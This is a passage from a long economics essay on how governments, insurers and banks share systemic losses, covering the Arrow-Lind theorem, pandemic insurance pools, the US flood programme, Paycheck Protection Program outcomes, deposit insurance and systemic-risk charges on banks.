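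n × ½A × Var(Z)/n² = A × Var(Z)/(2n)

which approaches zero as n grows.

The event with a 1% chance each year of costing all 10,000 firms $100,000 each would cause a total loss of $1 billion. If 100 million taxpayers share that loss, each loses $10. If they each earn $50,000 and have a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 4, together they would pay only about $4,000 a year to avoid the uncertainty, on top of the expected loss of $10 million. Private capital to cover the same event, at an 8% return, costs about $79 million a year.

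This result holds even if the state does not have many projects that balance one another. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* quotes Arrow and Lind as saying that the essential point is the "risk-spreading aspect of government investment". Samuelson had made much the same point about insurance companies and their owners. A company with 100 million shareholders could therefore bear the $1 billion loss as cheaply as the state, if it avoided the tax and management problems that make insurers' capital expensive.

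The Arrow-Lind theorem has strict conditions, and a pandemic violates at least two of them. One is that each person's share of the risk must become negligible as the population grows. Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, pointed out that this condition fails when a project has to grow with the population. Pandemic relief has to grow this way, because a country with twice as many taxpayers also has about twice as many closed businesses.

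The loss must also be independent of taxpayers' other income. Foldes and Rees thought this unrealistic even for ordinary investments in infrastructure, whose returns rise and fall with national income. They also showed that the tax system can link a loss to taxpayers' incomes even when the two were originally unrelated. If the government pays for a loss by raising the income tax rate, what each person owes depends on that person's income, and the rate depends on everyone's income.

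Magill (1984), in *On the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, worked out what remains when incomes and the project move together. In terms of a loss Z, the total cost of the risk approaches the average across taxpayers of

cov(u′(y), Z) / E[u′(y)]

where y is a taxpayer's income without the loss, and u′(y) is the value to that person of one more dollar. The number of taxpayers no longer appears in the formula. If Z is large in the years when people are poor and need each dollar more, the cost is positive, and adding taxpayers does not reduce it. The same reasoning makes a project that earns money in a slump worth more than its expected return.

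If a pandemic cuts every taxpayer's income by 3.5%, covering $1 of expected loss costs taxpayers the equivalent of $1.15. That is the same markup as under perfect sharing, and it does not change whether there are a million taxpayers or a billion. If incomes fall by 20%, the cost is $2.40. The $1.15 is probably too low, but both figures are well below the $3.30 to $4.10 that private capital would imply for full pandemic cover. Arrow and Lind's theorem is the wrong defence of public pandemic insurance, but the state still has an advantage because it does not have to pay investors to keep trillions of dollars ready.

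### Borrowing from the future

Even if everyone alive shares a common loss perfectly, people not yet born could bear part of it, but not through a market. Gordon and Varian (1985) explain in *Intergenerational Risk Sharing* that nobody can buy a risky contract on behalf of the unborn, because no court would make them honour it if it lost money. A government can commit them to sharing the loss by issuing debt that they will have to repay.

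In a basic model of risk sharing between generations, each generation earns a wage w when young and saves all of it. It then receives a random gain or loss e, with mean zero and variance s, and consumes w + e when old. The gain or loss arrives after the previous generation has died and before the next is born. If the government passes half of it to the next generation, each generation bears half of its own gain or loss and half of its parents'. The variance of consumption falls to s/4 + s/4 = s/2. Dividing each shock among n generations reduces the variance to s/n, which approaches zero as n grows. A recession is an aggregate risk for the people living through it, but it becomes almost an individual risk when many generations pool their recessions.

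Interest weakens this result considerably. A debt grows before the next generation repays it, so passing on a dollar of loss costs the successors more than a dollar. If r is the amount by which interest exceeds population growth over a whole generation, the best policy still leaves each generation with a variance of

s × (1 − 1/(1+r)²)

however many generations take part. If interest exceeds population growth by 2 percentage points a year and a generation lasts 30 years, r is about 0.81 and 70% of the variance remains. If the gap is 1 point, 45% remains. Low interest rates therefore make a large difference to how much help the future can give.

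The model also assumes that shocks have no permanent effects. But a banking crisis that reduces output for decades already leaves later generations with part of the loss, so they are less able to take on more of it. And because society passes losses to later generations by saving and investing less, a long series of bad shocks could use up the country's capital.

Later generations may also refuse to pay. In one of Gordon and Varian's models, young voters slightly outnumber old ones and repeal the scheme as soon as it requires them to pay their parents. In another, the outcome depends on how much each side would spend on lobbying, and the scheme survives as long as the young expect to gain from it when they are old. Rangel and Zeckhauser warn that self-interested voters may defeat government attempts to share risk between generations. Debt is harder to cancel than a promised transfer because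 refusing to repay it means defaulting on bondholders.

### A fifty-year pool

Gründl and colleagues estimated how much spreading losses over time would help with their hypothetical policy for workers in jobs with personal contact. Every insurer selling the policy would have to join a pool for 50 years. The pool would collect premiums and pay claims, and a long-lived institution such as a government would borrow if the pool ran out of money. Each insurer would in effect bear the average of 50 years' losses instead of a single year's loss.

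A simulation covered 10,000 periods of 50 years, with a 1% chance of a pandemic each year. For an insurer with 1% of the market, the expected shortfall over the worst 1% of outcomes fell from $46 billion to $23 billion a year. The markup fell only from 4.41 to 3.99, because it responds weakly to expected shortfall in the regression.

This is a surprisingly small improvement. Suppose instead that every pandemic costs a fixed amount L. In a single year, the worst 1% of outcomes are exactly the years with a pandemic, so the expected shortfall is L. Over 50 years there is a 60.5% chance of no pandemic, 30.6% of one, 7.6% of two and 1.4% of three or more. The worst 1% of periods therefore contain three pandemics or occasionally more, with an average of about 3.2. Spread over 50 years, the expected shortfall is roughly 0.06 L a year, 94% less than in the single-year case.

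| | One year alone | Averaged over 50 years | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall in Gründl and colleagues' simulation, insurer with 1% of the market | $46 billion | $23 billion | 50% |
| Expected shortfall if every pandemic costs L | L | 0.06 L | 94% |

The difference comes from the heavy tail of the losses in the simulation. If all pandemics cost the same, a 50-year period would be very bad only if it contained several of them, but with a heavy tail, one enormous pandemic can be enough. In the simulation, a period contains half a pandemic and costs the insurer $23 billion in total, on average. The worst 1% of periods cost about $23 billion *a year*, fifty times as much, so they account for half of all the losses.

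Such periods are impossible for this policy because each would cost the industry about $115 trillion, nearly thirty times what the policy would pay if the entire American labour force claimed in one pandemic. The simulation therefore understates how much a pool could help when policies cap each customer's payout. With a fixed loss, the markup would fall from 4.41 to about 3.0 under the same regression. If it started at the more realistic 3.2, it would fall to about 2.1.

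Averaging helps only if the pool can pay on time. Suppose a pandemic costs $460 billion, a tenth of the paper's estimate, and the pool collects the expected loss of $4.6 billion each year. If a pandemic came in year 7, the pool would hold about $32 billion and have to borrow the other $428 billion. At 2% interest, repaying this over the remaining 43 years would cost about $15 billion a year, more than three times the original premium, and members would still need to save for the next pandemic.

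Gründl and colleagues note that insurers could respond by leaving the market for pandemic cover, even if the law requires those who stay to join the pool. The remaining members would then each owe more, giving them a reason to leave too. Lenders would worry about this before they lent. A government could guarantee the pool's debt with its power to tax, and $428 billion would be manageable for the United States, whose federal deficit was about $3.1 trillion in the 2020 fiscal year.

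### When the state cannot pay either

A government can replace lost income much more easily than lost output. If restaurants and factories are closed, a payment lets their workers buy a share of what other people are still producing, but it does not replace the meals and cars they would have made. One country can make up for some lost output by borrowing abroad and importing more, which the world as a whole cannot do. Heavy public spending while goods are scarce can also raise prices. American consumer prices rose by 9.1% in the year to June 2022, although economists disagree about how much of this came from pandemic relief and how much from disrupted supplies and expensive energy.

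Many states also cannot borrow when they most need to. According to the International Monetary Fund, by the end of 2020 rich countries had announced extra spending and tax relief worth about 13% of their yearly output, compared with about 4% in middle-income countries and less than 2% in the poorest. Zambia defaulted that November after missing an interest payment of $42.5 million. For people in such countries, a state guarantee to replace lost income would have been worth little, even if the government had broad legal power to tax.

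Even a rich state can promise too much. In September 2008 Ireland guaranteed about €440 billion of its banks' deposits and other debts, more than twice the country's yearly output. The banks had lent heavily against property, and the government relied so much on revenue from the property boom that tax receipts fell by about 30% between 2007 and 2009. Ireland was therefore in a similar position to AIG, having guaranteed debts that would cause losses just as its own income fell. It eventually put about €64 billion into the banks, and public debt rose from about 25% of yearly output in 2007 to about 120% in 2012.

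By November 2010, Ireland could no longer borrow from private investors at an affordable interest rate. It accepted an €85 billion rescue, of which €67.5 billion came from the International Monetary Fund and European lenders. They could help because Ireland was a small part of the European economy and their own credit was still good. A severe pandemic would leave fewer governments able to rescue others, and a country as large as the United States would have no lender big enough to rescue it.

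## The case against public insurance

A government may have enough money to pay for a disaster and still be a bad insurer. Sceptics of public insurance make four objections: governments charge too little for it, the people it protects take more risk, politicians influence who gets paid, and people who expect free aid do not insure beforehand. The evidence comes mostly from floods, farming and banking, and only some of it applies to pandemics.

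### What private insurers do better

Priest (1996), in *The Government, the Market, and the Problem of Catastrophic Loss*, listed three ways in which private insurers reduce risk. They pool independent losses. They sort customers by risk and charge the riskier ones more, which discourages some of them from taking the risk at all. And they use deductibles and exclusions to leave customers with part of each loss, which gives them a reason to be careful. Priest cited a study of Quebec, where fatal accidents rose by 9.6% after a new car insurance scheme stopped pricing by age, sex and driving record. The scheme also paid drivers regardless of fault, so the change in pricing may not explain the whole increase.

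Priest thought that democratic governments are bad at pooling risks, pricing them and limiting moral hazard. Their size hardly helps with pooling, because average losses can be predicted from a fairly small group, just as a polling company can estimate the behaviour of 80 million voters from a sample of about 1,000. Disaster aid also goes to losses that occur together, which are the hardest to pool. Voters object when the state charges some citizens more than others, and they reward politicians for generous benefits.

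His examples came from two draft government reports on disaster aid for farmers. In theory, a farmer who lost an entire crop could receive at most about 42% of its value. But local farmers sat on the committees that set the expected harvests. One Florida orchard owner got $51,000 after Hurricane Andrew, although the orchard had grossed $26,833 the year before. Three counties received 45% of all national aid for lost turnip greens, though none had reported planting any before the aid began. Investigators look for abuses, so these cases do not show how common abuse was. However, the investigators also found that committees usually did not reduce aid for farmers who had failed to irrigate or fertilise.

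Priest's argument is less convincing about common shocks. He dismisses spreading a loss among taxpayers as redistribution, because the total loss stays the same and the main defence of spreading it is that a dollar matters less to people who have more. But people buy insurance for the same reason, and a loss that would ruin a few thousand firms does far less harm when millions of taxpayers share it. His points about prices and carelessness do not depend on the redistribution claim and need a separate answer.

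### The American flood programme

Private insurers in the United States largely gave up flood cover after the Mississippi flood of 1927, and Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968. The program has 4.6 million policies covering $1.3 trillion, according to Orrick's *Congressional Research Service details potential impacts of National Flood Insurance Program lapse* (2025).

The Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026) traces the programme's debts. The programme owed $917 million in 1997 and had repaid all of it by 2003. After Hurricane Katrina and the other storms of 2005, it borrowed $16.6 billion in one fiscal year. In 2017 it reached its legal borrowing limit of $30.4 billion, and Congress cancelled $16 billion of the debt so that the programme could keep paying claims. It borrowed another $2 billion in February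 2025 and now owes $22.5 billion, nearly five times its yearly revenue of about $4.6 billion. Since 2005 it has repaid $2.8 billion of its loans and paid $6.2 billion in interest.

Congress designed the programme to borrow after extreme events, so the debt alone does not prove that premiums were too low. The distribution of claims is better evidence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that repeatedly flooded properties whose owners have not made them safer account for about 2.5% of policies but 48% of claims by value. The average policy in this group has therefore cost about 36 times as much in claims as the average policy outside it. This ratio overstates the difference in future risk, because the group consists of properties that have already had several claims. Even so, a private insurer would have raised their premiums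 sharply or dropped them.

In October 2021 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the federal flood insurance programme, began basing premiums on the risk of each property. But Congress limits yearly increases to 18% for main homes and 25% for other policies, so it could take until 2037 for 95% of policies to reach their full price, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program*. This fits Priest's explanation well, because the government knows how to price flood risk better and the obstacle is political.

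Low premiums have not persuaded many people to buy flood insurance. FEMA estimates that about 4% of American homeowners have it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Properties at severe risk outnumber federal policies by more than three to one, according to Insurance Business' *Flood insurance is vanishing where the water is rising fastest* (2026). The law requires cover in mapped flood zones, but many families let it lapse after taking out a mortgage, and lenders can do little to stop this once they have sold the loan. GAO wants Congress to extend the requirement to more homes, Walton (2026) reported in *Federal Water Tap, October 5, 2026*.

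Expected aid only partly explains why homeowners go without flood insurance. GAO's *Pandemic Risk* (2023) compares an average flood insurance payment of about $69,000 with an average disaster grant of about $5,000 per household, so a grant is a poor substitute for a policy. Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Flood Insurance?*, found that grants reduced the amount of coverage people bought but not the number of buyers. Many homeowners probably go uninsured because they underestimate the danger.

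### Whether public cover displaces private cover

Cummins added that cheap public insurance can crowd out private insurance, including catastrophe bonds, which he considered more efficient. He wanted Congress to drastically overhaul or replace the flood programme, for example by requiring private insurers to offer flood cover and reinsuring them.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped selling airlines more than minimal cover for damage on the ground, so the federal government provided it temporarily. Private insurers soon returned, but the airlines complained about the insurers' prices and the government extended its own cover (Gron and Sykes, *A Role for Government?*, 2002). Congress did not let the programme lapse until December 2014.

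Public insurance need not crowd out private insurers if it charges enough. By law, the California Earthquake Authority must base its premiums on expected losses, although it charges somewhat less in the riskiest areas. Cummins found that about 150 companies sold earthquake cover in the state in 2004 and that the authority collected only 47% of the premiums. But the share of eligible homes with earthquake cover fell from 33% in 1996 to 13.6% in 2003, because most owners thought it too expensive for what it covered. Basing premiums on expected losses therefore addressed the complaints about underpricing and crowding out but left most homes without earthquake cover.

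Crowding out matters less for pandemics, because private insurers sell so little cover for lost income. Public cover might even help a market develop. GAO notes that private reinsurers have offered more terrorism cover since the federal government began sharing the losses in 2002. However, a very cheap public scheme could discourage investors from developing pandemic bonds.

### The proposed federal pandemic scheme

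In May 2020 members of Congress introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, which never passed. It would have covered up to $750 billion of firms' lost income. Insurers that chose to take part would have paid a deductible and 5% of the losses above it, and the government would have paid the rest.

In *Government insurance for business interruption losses from pandemics*, Klein and Weston (2020) agreed that private insurers cannot provide this cover on a large scale, but thought the bill had serious flaws. Its drafters assumed that business interruption policies cover wages, when wage cover is optional. An owner could therefore collect on a policy while laying off the staff. To protect workers, a scheme would have to make wage cover compulsory, which would cost much more.

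Klein and Weston also thought that even the insurers' small share could strain many companies. That share, 5 percent of $750 billion, would be $37.5 billion on top of the deductibles, and the claims would come from every state in the same months. Klein and Weston expected politics to make any scheme less efficient and possibly less fair.

The government's own cost would be easy to overlook. If a pandemic exhausted the $750 billion once every 35 years, the government's 95% share would average about $20 billion a year. GAO points out that if premiums are too low to cover such a cost, Congress may not notice the shortfall until a pandemic comes. The potential cost is also much larger than for floods. Claims in the flood programme's worst year totalled $17.8 billion, while the Paycheck Protection Program, the main American relief scheme for businesses in 2020 and 2021, cost $792 billion.

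Underpricing pandemic insurance, however, distorts people's decisions less than underpricing flood insurance, which encourages people to build houses in places that flood. For the hypothetical policy that pays restaurant staff $24,000 in a pandemic, the expected claim is $240 a year. If the state charged half of that, each worker would gain $120 a year, which is too little to attract many people to restaurant work.

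Some of the strongest critics of public insurance make an exception for pandemics. The R Street Institute's *We Oppose Nearly Every Government Insurance Program* (2020) endorsed the idea of a pandemic scheme, although the think tank had opposed public cover for floods, crops and terrorism. Lehmann (2020), in *Insuring against a Pandemic*, told Congress that the proposals carried little or no moral hazard because a business owner can do almost nothing to avoid a pandemic. He recommended against subsidizing liability insurance or workers' compensation, since employers influence how many people catch a disease on their premises.

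Lehmann doubted that premiums should reflect risk, though he had always favoured this for other public insurance. He worried that restaurants and gyms would face "punishingly expensive" premiums and most would not buy, and that those that did might stay open to avoid making a claim. The second worry seems exaggerated, because a restaurant with no insurance has even more reason to stay open. But he was right that sorting customers by risk, which Priest considered a strength of private insurance, would leave out the firms that most need help.

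A firm has some control over how well it survives a pandemic, because it chooses how much cash to keep and how much to borrow. Owners who expect generous cover may keep less in reserve. A deductible or a waiting period before payments start would limit this problem.

### Relief without a scheme

The main reply to the sceptics, made by Cutler and Zeckhauser, is that governments usually pay after a disaster anyway. If aid is inevitable, the fair comparison is between a scheme agreed in advance and improvised relief. Priest would have preferred to end disaster aid, but he conceded that this might be "fanciful" and recommended public schemes with proper premiums and deductibles as the next best option. Jaffee and Russell (2006), in *Should Governments Provide Catastrophe Insurance?*, likewise wanted governments that must insure to set premiums and reserves as a competitive private insurer would.

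The Paycheck Protection Program was an enormous, improvised relief effort. Banks lent small firms money that the government would repay if the firms spent enough of it on wages and certain other costs. *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor et al., 2022) found that 94% of small businesses eventually received at least one loan. Its estimate of the effect on jobs drew partly on earlier research that used payroll records to compare firms just below the usual limit of 500 employees with slightly larger firms that could not apply.

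"The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program: Where Did the Money Go and Why Did It Go There?" (2022) estimated that the programme, which gave forgivable loans to small US businesses during the pandemic, preserved 2 to 3 million job-years (one job kept for one year) over 14 months. Each job-year cost between $169,000 and $258,000. Only 23% to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs, which implies that a typical preserved job paid about $58,000 a year. The rest went to owners, shareholders, creditors and suppliers, and about three quarters of the total benefited the richest fifth of households. Some of this money may have saved firms that would have closed permanently, a benefit that the cost per job does not fully reflect.

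Autor and colleagues blamed the waste on missing information. The United States had no system to identify which firms had lost income, so it paid nearly all firms. Other rich countries had better records and directed more of their aid to firms in trouble.

This supports the case for planning ahead, but not for the bill that Klein and Weston criticised. Lehmann told Congress that only about 37% of American businesses had business interruption insurance, and he expected fewer than a third to buy the pandemic cover. Congress would still have had to help the rest, and it would have known no more about their losses. GAO suggests denying aid to firms that chose not to insure, but doubts that Congress could stick to this in a pandemic. The expectation of aid is a bigger problem with pandemics than with floods, because a small firm could get a forgivable loan worth two and a half months of wages,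 while a flooded household typically gets a small grant. A scheme that covered every employer automatically, with payroll records already on file, would avoid most of these problems.

Improvised aid also gives politicians more influence over who gets paid. *The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments* (Garrett and Sobel, 2003) found that in the 1990s, American presidents declared more disasters in states that mattered to them politically, and more money went to states whose members of Congress sat on the committees overseeing FEMA. The paper attributed nearly half of all disaster relief to politics instead of need. A contract with a fixed trigger leaves less room for political influence, although politicians still write the contract.

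### Banks and the expectation of rescue

Moral hazard is a much stronger objection to public insurance for banks than to pandemic insurance for businesses such as restaurants, which cannot cause a pandemic. A bank can make a banking crisis more likely by lending recklessly. Its insured depositors do not need to ask what it does with their money, and its shareholders keep the profits if its gambles succeed.

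Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?*, compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997. After allowing for economic growth, inflation, interest rates and similar factors, they found that banking crises were more likely in countries with explicit deposit insurance, especially where cover was generous, the government ran the scheme, or regulation and the courts were weak. Countries with fragile banks may be more likely to adopt deposit insurance. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache tried to correct for this by modelling which countries adopted it, but such corrections are never fully reliable.

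Later work also found benefits. Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu (2014), in *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?*, studied 4,109 listed banks in 96 countries. Banks in countries with deposit insurance took more risk in 2004–2006 but were safer during the crisis of 2007–2009, when the guarantee reassured depositors. The harm in good years outweighed the benefit during the crisis, but by less where supervision was good.

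A German court case gives clearer evidence of cause and effect. Public savings banks lost their state guarantees after a lawsuit that ended in 2001, while other German banks had never had them. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) found that the savings banks then stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers, while the other banks did not.

Deposit insurance is an explicit promise. In *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016) used put options to look for an unwritten promise to rescue the whole financial sector. A put option pays the holder when a share or an index falls below a set price, so an investor can insure against a crash in bank shares by buying either an option on each bank or one option on an index of them all.

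Suppose two banks are worth $100 each. An option on either bank pays the amount by which its value falls below $50, and an option on the index pays the amount by which their combined value falls below $100. If one bank fails and becomes worthless, the separate options pay $50 in total, but the index option pays nothing because the other bank is still worth $100. If both fail, the separate options pay $100 in total, and so does the index option. The separate options therefore cost more, and the price difference depends on how often a bank fails alone.

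If a crisis makes a joint failure more likely, both kinds of protection become more expensive by the same amount, so the gap between their prices stays the same. That gap would shrink if failures that used to happen separately now happened together.

An expected rescue changes this. Suppose that whenever both banks would otherwise fail, the government saves one, which is then worth $80, and lets the other fail. The separate options pay $50 for the failed bank, but the index option pays only $20, because the rescue limits the sector's losses without protecting every bank in it. The table shows the expected payments, ignoring the extra that investors pay for protection against a crash.

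| | Separate options | Index option | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm: 1% chance that one bank fails alone, 1% that both fail | $1.50 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Crisis: 1% chance that one fails alone, 5% that both fail, no rescue | $5.50 | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| The same crisis with the rescue | $3.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |

The 2011 working paper found that in the American data the gap widened from 0.8 cents per dollar insured before the crisis to 3.8 cents during it, with a peak of 12.5 cents, even though bank shares were moving together more closely. The gap tended to widen when the government announced support and to narrow when support seemed less likely. An expected rescue explains this pattern better than ordinary changes in risk do. The paper also estimates that the guarantee made up as much as half of the sector's value during the crisis, but this estimate depends much more on its model.

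These prices do not show that expected rescues caused the reckless mortgage lending before 2007. The gap was small then, perhaps because investors saw little danger of a crash. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu found in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* that after Lehman Brothers failed, investors thought a rescue of the largest American banks was much less likely than before.

Deposit insurance for banks has also been underpriced. From 1996 to 2006, more than 90% of insured American banks paid nothing for it, because the law prevented the fund from charging most banks while its reserves were above a set level. During those years, banks built up much of the mortgage risk that later ruined some of them.

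Governments rescue banks even when they have not promised to, so refusing to promise anything would not solve this problem. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, more than 90% of its deposits were uninsured, mostly because the accounts exceeded the $250,000 limit. Within two days the federal government had guaranteed all of them. Protecting uninsured depositors there and at Signature Bank cost about $16 billion, which the government recovered through a special charge on other banks, mainly large ones. Neither those banks nor the protected depositors had paid for this extra cover beforehand.

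## The case for limiting the risk at its source

Insurance mostly divides a loss after it has happened. Some economists and public health officials would rather spend money on making the loss smaller. They argue that earlier decisions partly determine the size of a systemic loss, for instance by affecting how similar banks become or how long a new virus can spread before anyone notices it. The expectation of rescue can make the problem worse, because governments are more likely to help banks that fail together than a bank that fails alone. This gives banks a reason to copy one another.

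### When diversified banks fail together

Diversification protects a bank for the same reason that pooling protects an insurer. But two banks that spread their money evenly over the same assets hold identical portfolios, so investment losses that ruin one will also ruin the other.

Suppose there are two assets worth 100 each, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing 60. Two banks each invest 100, and a bank fails if it loses more than its capital of 25. If they buy different assets, each bank has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If each bank instead puts 50 into each asset, each bank loses at least 30 when either asset falls, which is more than its capital. Both banks then fail whenever at least one asset falls, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

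With capital of 35, both banks would survive a loss of 30. They would fail only if both assets fell, so mixing would leave the chance that both banks fail at 1% and cut each bank's own chance of failing from 10% to 1%.

A careful bank would make the right choice for the system in both cases. With capital of 25, mixing raises its own chance of failure to 19% as well, so it would mix only if it had underestimated the possible loss. The bank's interest can conflict with the system's when losses come in different sizes. Suppose each asset has a 10% chance of losing 60 and a 2% chance of losing 80. A bank with capital of 35 and only one asset now has a 12% chance of failing. Banks that mix can survive a single loss of 60, but a single loss of 80 costs each of them 40 and ruins both. They fail if either asset loses 80, which has a 3.96% chance of happening, or if both lose 60, which adds 1%.

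| | Own chance of failing, separate assets | Own chance, mixed | Chance both fail, separate assets | Chance both fail, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of 25, possible loss of 60 | 10% | 19% | 1% | 19% |
| Capital of 35, possible loss of 60 | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Capital of 35, possible losses of 60 and 80 | 12% | 5% | 1.4% | 5% |

In the last case, mixing more than halves each bank's own risk but more than triples the chance of a joint failure. It removes a 21% chance that exactly one bank fails and adds 3.5 percentage points to the chance that both do. Mixing therefore does net harm if a joint failure costs society more than six times as much as a single one. This is plausible, because a surviving bank can buy a failed bank's loans and take over its customers, but after a joint failure hardly anyone who understands the loans has money to buy them.

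Wagner (2010) proved a general version of this result in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*. If a systemic crisis costs more than the same failures would if they happened separately, full diversification is not best for society, and the best amount may be arbitrarily low. The analysis also applies to insurance between banks, so banks that sell one another protection can create the same danger as banks that buy the same assets.

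A joint failure can be worse even without these extra costs, simply because savers dislike losing everything at once. In Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi (2012), in *Inefficient Diversification*, a saver has one deposit in each of two banks. A bank repays c if it survives and a smaller amount α if it fails. If the banks fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and both fail with probability p₁₂, the saver's expected utility is

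p₁₂ u(2α) + (p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁₂) u(c + α) + (1 − p₁ − p₂ + p₁₂) u(2c)

The bankers care only about p₁ or p₂, but a saver who dislikes risk also cares about p₁₂. In the example with two sizes of loss, if failed banks repay 20 cents on the dollar, a saver with a coefficient of relative risk aversion above 2 would want the banks to stay separate. If failed banks repay 50 cents, the coefficient would have to be above about 4.5. The conflict disappears if savers are indifferent to risk, if losses do not lead to costly runs, or if each bank has its own set of independent assets to choose from.

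That last condition suggests a solution. With four assets, one bank could mix the first two and the other bank the last two. Each would still have a 5% chance of failing, but the chance of both failing would be only 0.25%. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) recommended this kind of "diverse diversification". In its model systems, the expected cost of multiple failures depended largely on how much risk banks took and how much their holdings differed. A regulator could therefore make the system safer by encouraging banks to hold different assets, possibly with less additional capital. However, a modern economy may not have enough independent assets for every bank to do this. Mortgages in different regions looked fairly independent until house prices fell across the United States.

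The damage to society also depends critically on how losses are distributed, as Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2011) found in *Diversification disasters*. The danger is greatest when the distribution has a heavy tail, so that a single loss can ruin everyone who shares it. Society may then be better off if banks share less risk, because a massive collapse becomes less likely, even though each bank would gain from sharing more.

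Diversification is much easier to defend when considering only one bank's risk. Ibragimov (2009), in *Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness*, found that it increases a single holder's risk only when tails are extremely heavy, as in the Lévy distribution, which has no finite average. Splitting a portfolio equally between two independent losses of this kind doubles the loss exceeded with any given probability. A bank cannot lose more than it owns, so its losses always have a finite average, and the case against diversification rests mainly on its effects on everyone else.

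### Charging banks for joint losses

A bank that copies its rivals imposes a cost on people who had no say in the decision. Economists call this cost an externality, and the usual remedy is to charge the bank for it. In the example with two sizes of loss, suppose a single failure costs the rest of the economy 10 and a joint failure costs 80. The expected cost is 3.3 a year if the banks hold separate assets and 4.0 if they mix. If a regulator charged each bank half of the expected cost, each would pay about 1.6 a year with separate assets and 2.0 with mixed ones. The banks would still be free to mix, but would do so only if the extra safety was worth the difference to their owners.

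Acharya, Pedersen, Philippon and Richardson proposed a practical version in *Measuring Systemic Risk* (2010). They define a bank's systemic expected shortfall as the amount of capital it can expect to lack when the whole banking system lacks capital:

SESᵢ = E[ z aᵢ − wᵢ | W < zA ]

Here aᵢ is the bank's assets, wᵢ is its equity, A and W are the totals for all banks, and z is the ratio of equity to assets that banks need to work normally. The banks' shortfalls add up to the system's shortfall, so a regulator can divide the cost of a crisis among the banks. Each bank would pay for its expected shortfall and for the losses it could impose on whoever guarantees its debts.

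To test the idea, Acharya and colleagues measured how heavily each financial company had borrowed and how far its shares fell on the stock market's worst days in the year before the crisis. Together these measures helped predict which shares would lose most in 2007 and 2008. They are more useful for comparing banks than for setting the overall level of the charge, because market prices gave little sign before mid-2007 that a crisis was close.

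The proposal also avoids a weakness of Kashyap, Rajan and Stein's capital insurance plan, which rewards a bank for failing along with its rivals. Acharya and colleagues considered making banks buy insurance that would pay the government rather than the bank. A bank that was more likely to fail in a crisis would then pay a higher premium, and it would get no payout if it failed.

Banks left to themselves would probably buy too little protection. *Risk Sharing Externalities* models specialist investors who could insure against a crisis but choose not to because cover is expensive, since everyone else's income also falls in a crisis. It finds that their choices leave society with too much risk. The high price partly reflects a real cost, as Borch's theorem implies, but the specialists ignore how their losses would deepen the crisis.

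Instead of adopting this charge, governments require the largest international banks to hold extra equity, between 1% and 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky regulators consider them). The surcharge depends on a bank's size, its links to other institutions, how hard it would be to replace, its complexity and its business abroad. None of these factors measures whether a bank owns the same assets as its rivals, so in the two-bank example the surcharge would be about the same whether the banks kept their assets separate or mixed them.

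Other rules deal with common exposures less directly. In stress tests, regulators calculate how all the large banks would fare in the same recession. They can also raise a countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks must build up when lending grows quickly and may use in a downturn. Borrowing for AI is a current example of a common exposure. The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

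A surcharge can help even if it ignores what banks have in common, because more capital makes similarity less dangerous. In the last row of the table, raising capital from 35 to 41 would let both mixed banks survive a single loss of 80. The chance that both fail would drop from 5% to 1.4%, the same as if they held separate assets.

### What more bank capital costs and prevents

In *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity requirements* (2010), the Basel Committee, which drafts international banking rules, estimated that raising the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets by one percentage point would raise loan rates by about 0.13 percentage points and reduce yearly output by about 0.09%. Its central estimate of the total cost of a banking crisis was 63% of a year's output, because some of the damage lasts. On these figures, an extra point of capital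 pays for itself if it prevents one crisis every 700 years. Assuming no lasting damage, the committee put the cost of a crisis at 19% of a year's output, so the extra point would have to prevent one about every 210 years.

Neither target looks demanding for countries that had been having a crisis every 20 to 25 years. But it is hard to know whether capital prevents crises at all. *Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter, Schularick and Taylor, 2021) examined 17 advanced economies since 1870 and found no sign that banking systems with more capital had fewer crises. Banks may have held more capital when their business was riskier, which would hide any preventive effect. Economies whose banks had more capital recovered faster after a crisis, so capital seems at least to reduce the damage.

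Bankers object that higher capital requirements slow lending, and the evidence partly supports them. In 2011, during the euro crisis, when equity was hard to raise, the European Banking Authority suddenly required some large banks to raise their capital ratios. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2019), in *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, found that these banks did so mostly by lending less, without raising new equity, and that firms that depended on them invested less and grew more slowly. Regulators introduced the surcharges for the largest banks gradually. Behn and Schramm (2020) studied large corporate loans in *The impact of G-SIB identification on bank lending* and found no effect on the total amount those banks lent, although they moved towards safer borrowers. The contrast suggests that regulators should raise requirements slowly and in good times.

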